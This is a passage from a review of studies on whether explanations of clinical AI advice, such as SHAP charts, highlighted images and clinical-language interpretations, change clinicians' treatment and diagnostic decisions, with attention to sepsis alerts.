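The researchers had only 24 decisions per version, so they could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. Because the order was fixed, the higher ratings may also partly reflect growing familiarity with the tool.

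The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends the same treatment for everyone in a group. The SHAP chart showed why the patient belonged to a group, but not why that group should receive a particular treatment. One clinician couldn't see why low blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, should lead to fluids instead of a vasopressor, and rejected the advice. Another had expected the pressure in a central vein to matter and spent extra effort guessing what the recommendation was based on.

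The recordings revealed four ways of dealing with the advice:

- Seven clinicians ignored it and relied on their own assessment.
- Twelve negotiated with it, for example by accepting the fluid recommendation but not the vasopressor.
- Three either followed it completely, usually when they were unsure, or ignored it.
- Two accepted at least part of it every time.

The researchers found no sign that the advice had affected 45 of the 72 decisions made with it. Clinicians accepted the advice completely in only 12. Some of the others used the charts as evidence to argue with, and the same kind of chart could persuade one clinician and put off another. If these effects cancel out, the average will not change even though the explanations affected individual decisions.

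In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested whether negotiating leads to good decisions. They recruited 228 American critical-care physicians and gave each four to six complicated sepsis cases. Five experienced specialists had already rated every possible treatment, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

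The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one form of advice and withheld the advice for one case. They calculated how often physicians would have chosen an optimal treatment if they had always followed the advice.

| Form of advice | Optimal if always followed | Optimal choices observed |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
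| One to three options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. When it was poor, they often chose a similar plan, such as the same amount of fluid with a different decision about vasopressors. These similar plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans that differed more. Recording only whether physicians followed the advice would not have shown this.

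It is unclear whether the advice improved choices, since none of its three forms differed significantly from no advice. The single recommendation came close, and it led to significantly better choices than showing options to avoid.

The experiment is relevant to how much a screen should show, though it did not compare advice with and without reasons. The simplest form of advice worked best, whereas earlier research had suggested that less prescriptive advice would leave physicians more room to think for themselves. Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that physicians who saw several options spent their effort interpreting the advice instead of the patient's condition. A long feature list could have the same drawback.

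### Image explanations and a biased model

Accuracy is easier to measure when a case has an established diagnosis. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the cases came with AI predictions, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians (226) also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray.

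Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were correct 73% of the time. The table shows changes in accuracy from that baseline.

| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
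| Biased models | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The harm from the biased predictions was much larger than the benefit from the standard ones. Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased predictions and added 1.5 points to the benefit of the standard model, but neither difference was statistically significant. Showing clinicians what a model relied on did not reliably help them notice that it was wrong.

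Other experiments also suggest that most of the benefit comes from the prediction rather than the explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans without AI, then with AI predictions, and finally with explanations as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the explanations, but the second increase was not significant.

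Comparing explained AI advice with no AI advice can make explanations look more useful than they are. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that 121 participants had a sensitivity of about 0.6 with AI and 0.10 with a standard clinical rule. But sensitivity was nearly the same in all three AI groups, which saw either feature contributions, similar examples or only general figures on the model's performance, so the model's advice may have caused the whole improvement.

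DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople looked at images of skin, and adding explanations to AI recommendations did more harm than good in some situations. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of psychiatric prescribing in which explanations failed to protect clinicians from deliberately poor advice, and an experiment outside medicine in which explanations made people follow an AI more, but poor explanations had as much effect as good ones.

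### SHAP charts and clinical language

Explanations can change decisions when they are written in terms that clinicians use. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), Hur and colleagues asked 63 surgeons and physicians to decide on blood products for patients awaiting surgery, once before seeing the system's advice and once after.

Clinicians saw the advice in three versions: the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with the chart and an interpretation in clinical language. For example, haemoglobin might have the longest bar in the SHAP chart, and the clinical interpretation might be that the patient is anaemic and the operation usually causes heavy bleeding.

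A common way to measure acceptance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − initial decision) / (advice − initial decision)

A doctor who plans two units of blood, sees a recommendation of four and changes the plan to three has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means that the doctor accepted it completely.

Among trainee doctors, the average was 0.51 with the result alone, 0.59 with the SHAP chart and 0.73 with the clinical interpretation. Among senior staff, the averages were 0.34, 0.57 and 0.73. Ratings of usability, trust and satisfaction rose too. But in the surgical departments, acceptance did not differ significantly between the versions.

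The third version included the SHAP chart, so the experiment tested adding clinical language to the chart, not replacing it. It measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability but not whether the final decisions were right, and greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice was better than the doctor's first plan.

A sepsis alert that reads "fast heart rate and high white cell count, consistent with infection" is easier to understand than two bars on a chart, but "consistent with infection" is a medical interpretation that the model didn't calculate. If clinical language makes all alerts more persuasive, clinicians will also find false alerts more convincing.

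### What clinicians say they want

When asked, clinicians strongly support explanations. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 intensive-care and emergency clinicians at Emory, one of the two universities behind DeepAISE. All of them rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding an AI's output increases their trust. The same share agreed that relying too much on AI puts patients at risk.

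Of these clinicians, 75% would trust an AI recommendation for a stable patient, 47% for a deteriorating ward patient and 44% for a critically ill one. Sepsis alerts therefore concern the kinds of patients for whom they were least willing to trust AI.

In interviews that used mock alerts about intravenous fluids, 7 of 11 Emory clinicians preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the study behind the recommendation. Clinicians can use such a link to check the evidence for the general advice, but not to see which features produced one patient's score. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues, 2025), a review of studies on sepsis care, found that staff also wanted explanations of alerts. They said that experience with a system, external validation and colleagues' recommendations helped to build trust too.

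Feature charts can be popular because they confirm what clinicians already believe. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP charts, and many felt the charts matched their clinical experience. One clinician liked seeing a familiar heart-failure marker at the top because it "matches what I would have guessed". Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. A chart that matches clinicians' expectations is plausible, but it may not accurately reflect how the model made its prediction.

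Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to use the output and act on it, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures.

*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) reports the same request from HIV care staff in South Carolina. The researchers showed 16 staff members a prototype that used LIME to explain a patient's risk of treatment failure. One participant, who could already judge the risk from the patient's viral load, said, "I need something to intervene on."

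That participant imagined a display that attributed 20 points of a 67% risk to drug use and 15 to homelessness, and would then have asked social workers to look for housing. Clinicians who want something to act on may thus be inclined to treat the causes of a score as causes of the patient's problem.

### Accuracy, familiarity and disagreement

Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care. The clinicians were not very worried when shown correct alerts with two conflicting sets of reasons. They cared more about whether the alerts were accurate and would assess the patient themselves anyway. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great".

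This tolerance makes sense when staff know that an alert is correct. On a ward, they don't yet know whether a new alert is correct, and they may be reading the reasons to find out. Rahman and colleagues used only correct alerts, so their interviews can't show how conflicting reasons would affect the response to a false one, though one senior doctor said that information out of context could make a decision less certain.

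Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and become less important as clinicians see how well it works. This is plausible and fits what staff at Johns Hopkins said about TREWS, but it is a forecast. None of the 14 participants had experience with AI-driven decision support, and the researchers did not follow them over time. Hospitals also keep taking on junior staff, who the participants thought would benefit most from explanations, so a hospital can't assume that everyone will stop needing explanations.

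Besides familiarity, disagreement between the clinician and the AI seems to affect demand for explanations. One of Wu and colleagues' participants would open an explanation if the AI rated a patient as high-risk and their own impression was moderate or low, but probably not if the two agreed. Rahman and colleagues similarly suggest that senior clinicians mainly use explanations when a result is unexpected or offers something new.

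This would be a reason to keep the alert short and make details available on request, which several participants in Rahman and colleagues' interviews also wanted. However, such a display would do little to prevent automation bias, because a nurse who wrongly agrees with a false alert has no reason to open the list.

The list could make some decisions worse. In the invented example, staff who saw only the score decided not to act on 65 alerts, and 61 of those were false. If staff open the list mainly when they disagree with an alert, they will usually be right already, and a convincing list may lead them to reverse a correct decision. The list helps only if staff change their minds more often when the alert is true than when it is false.

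The evidence for this pattern comes mostly from what clinicians say they would do. The eye-tracking experiment offers little support, since doctors paid more attention to unsafe recommendations but did not clearly spend more time on the explanations. That study was small, and the doctors saw all the explanations at once without having to ask for them. A live system could settle the question by recording when staff open the list and whether they already agreed with the alert.

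### Why requests and decisions differ

Clinicians ask for explanations, but feature charts and highlighted images have rarely changed their decisions by much. This is partly because researchers have tested something other than what clinicians want. Clinicians who ask for transparency may want evidence that the model works, an indication of how certain its prediction is, or a suggestion about what to do, none of which a feature list provides.

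Giving reasons for a score may also affect whether clinicians use a system at all. In an experiment, researchers show the advice to every participant, but hospital staff can close an alert or stop reading it. If sceptical staff try an accurate system because it includes a feature list, patients could benefit even if the list never changes how anyone interprets a particular score. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

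Many studies are too small to detect modest effects, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that explanations have no effect. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 evaluations of clinical explanations, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians.

Observed decisions are better evidence of whether a list helps staff judge an alert than stated preferences are. In the two studies by Nagendran's team, doctors' ratings of explanations predicted neither what they prescribed nor where they looked. In the 2023 think-aloud study, ratings rose while agreement stayed the same. Stated preferences are useful for designing a screen that staff will accept, but hospitals should not treat them as evidence that the screen makes care safer.

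### From treatment advice and images to sepsis alerts

No published randomised trial seems to have given some staff sepsis alerts with reasons and others the same alerts without them. The closest study of a sepsis risk score, the ImmunoScore test by Watson and colleagues, did not measure decisions. Evidence about alerts with reasons therefore has to come from other tasks.

Explanations might be more useful for alerts than for treatment advice. A doctor choosing a fluid dose is already looking at the patient's data. An alert interrupts a nurse who may be caring for another patient and now has to decide whether this one needs attention, and the explanation can show a recent result that the nurse hasn't seen. In the prescribing experiments, the relevant data were already on the screen or in the room, so the explanations had less chance to help.

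The benefit could also be smaller on a busy ward. Participants in the prescribing experiments typically spent about one and a half minutes on each case and had no other patients to look after. Nearly all of them were doctors, whereas systems such as COMPOSER send their alerts to nurses, who often have to persuade a doctor to act. A nurse might use the list to persuade the doctor even if it didn't affect the nurse's own judgment.

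The share of wrong advice also matters. Clinicians in a one-hour experiment can't learn how often a model is right. Staff who have seen four false alerts for every true one may be much more sceptical of an alert alone, so the reasons given for it could influence them more. It isn't clear whether this would help them find the true alerts or make them act on more alerts, whether true or false.

Findings from imaging studies apply only partly to sepsis alerts. Feature lists may be better than highlighted images at exposing wrong data, because a nurse can check a named measurement. But a highlighted image can reveal a bad model by marking an area unrelated to the disease, whereas a false sepsis alert usually lists real abnormalities. If clinicians struggled to reject biased predictions with image explanations, they may find it at least as hard to reject a false alert whose reasons all make medical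 sense.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an experiment in which clinicians saw ten cases with the features and their contributions shuffled, without being told the explanations were faulty. A sepsis study could do the same with simulated patients, showing some staff the model's real list and others a shuffled one, for both true and false alerts. If the two groups responded alike, staff would be reacting to the presence of a list and not to its contents.
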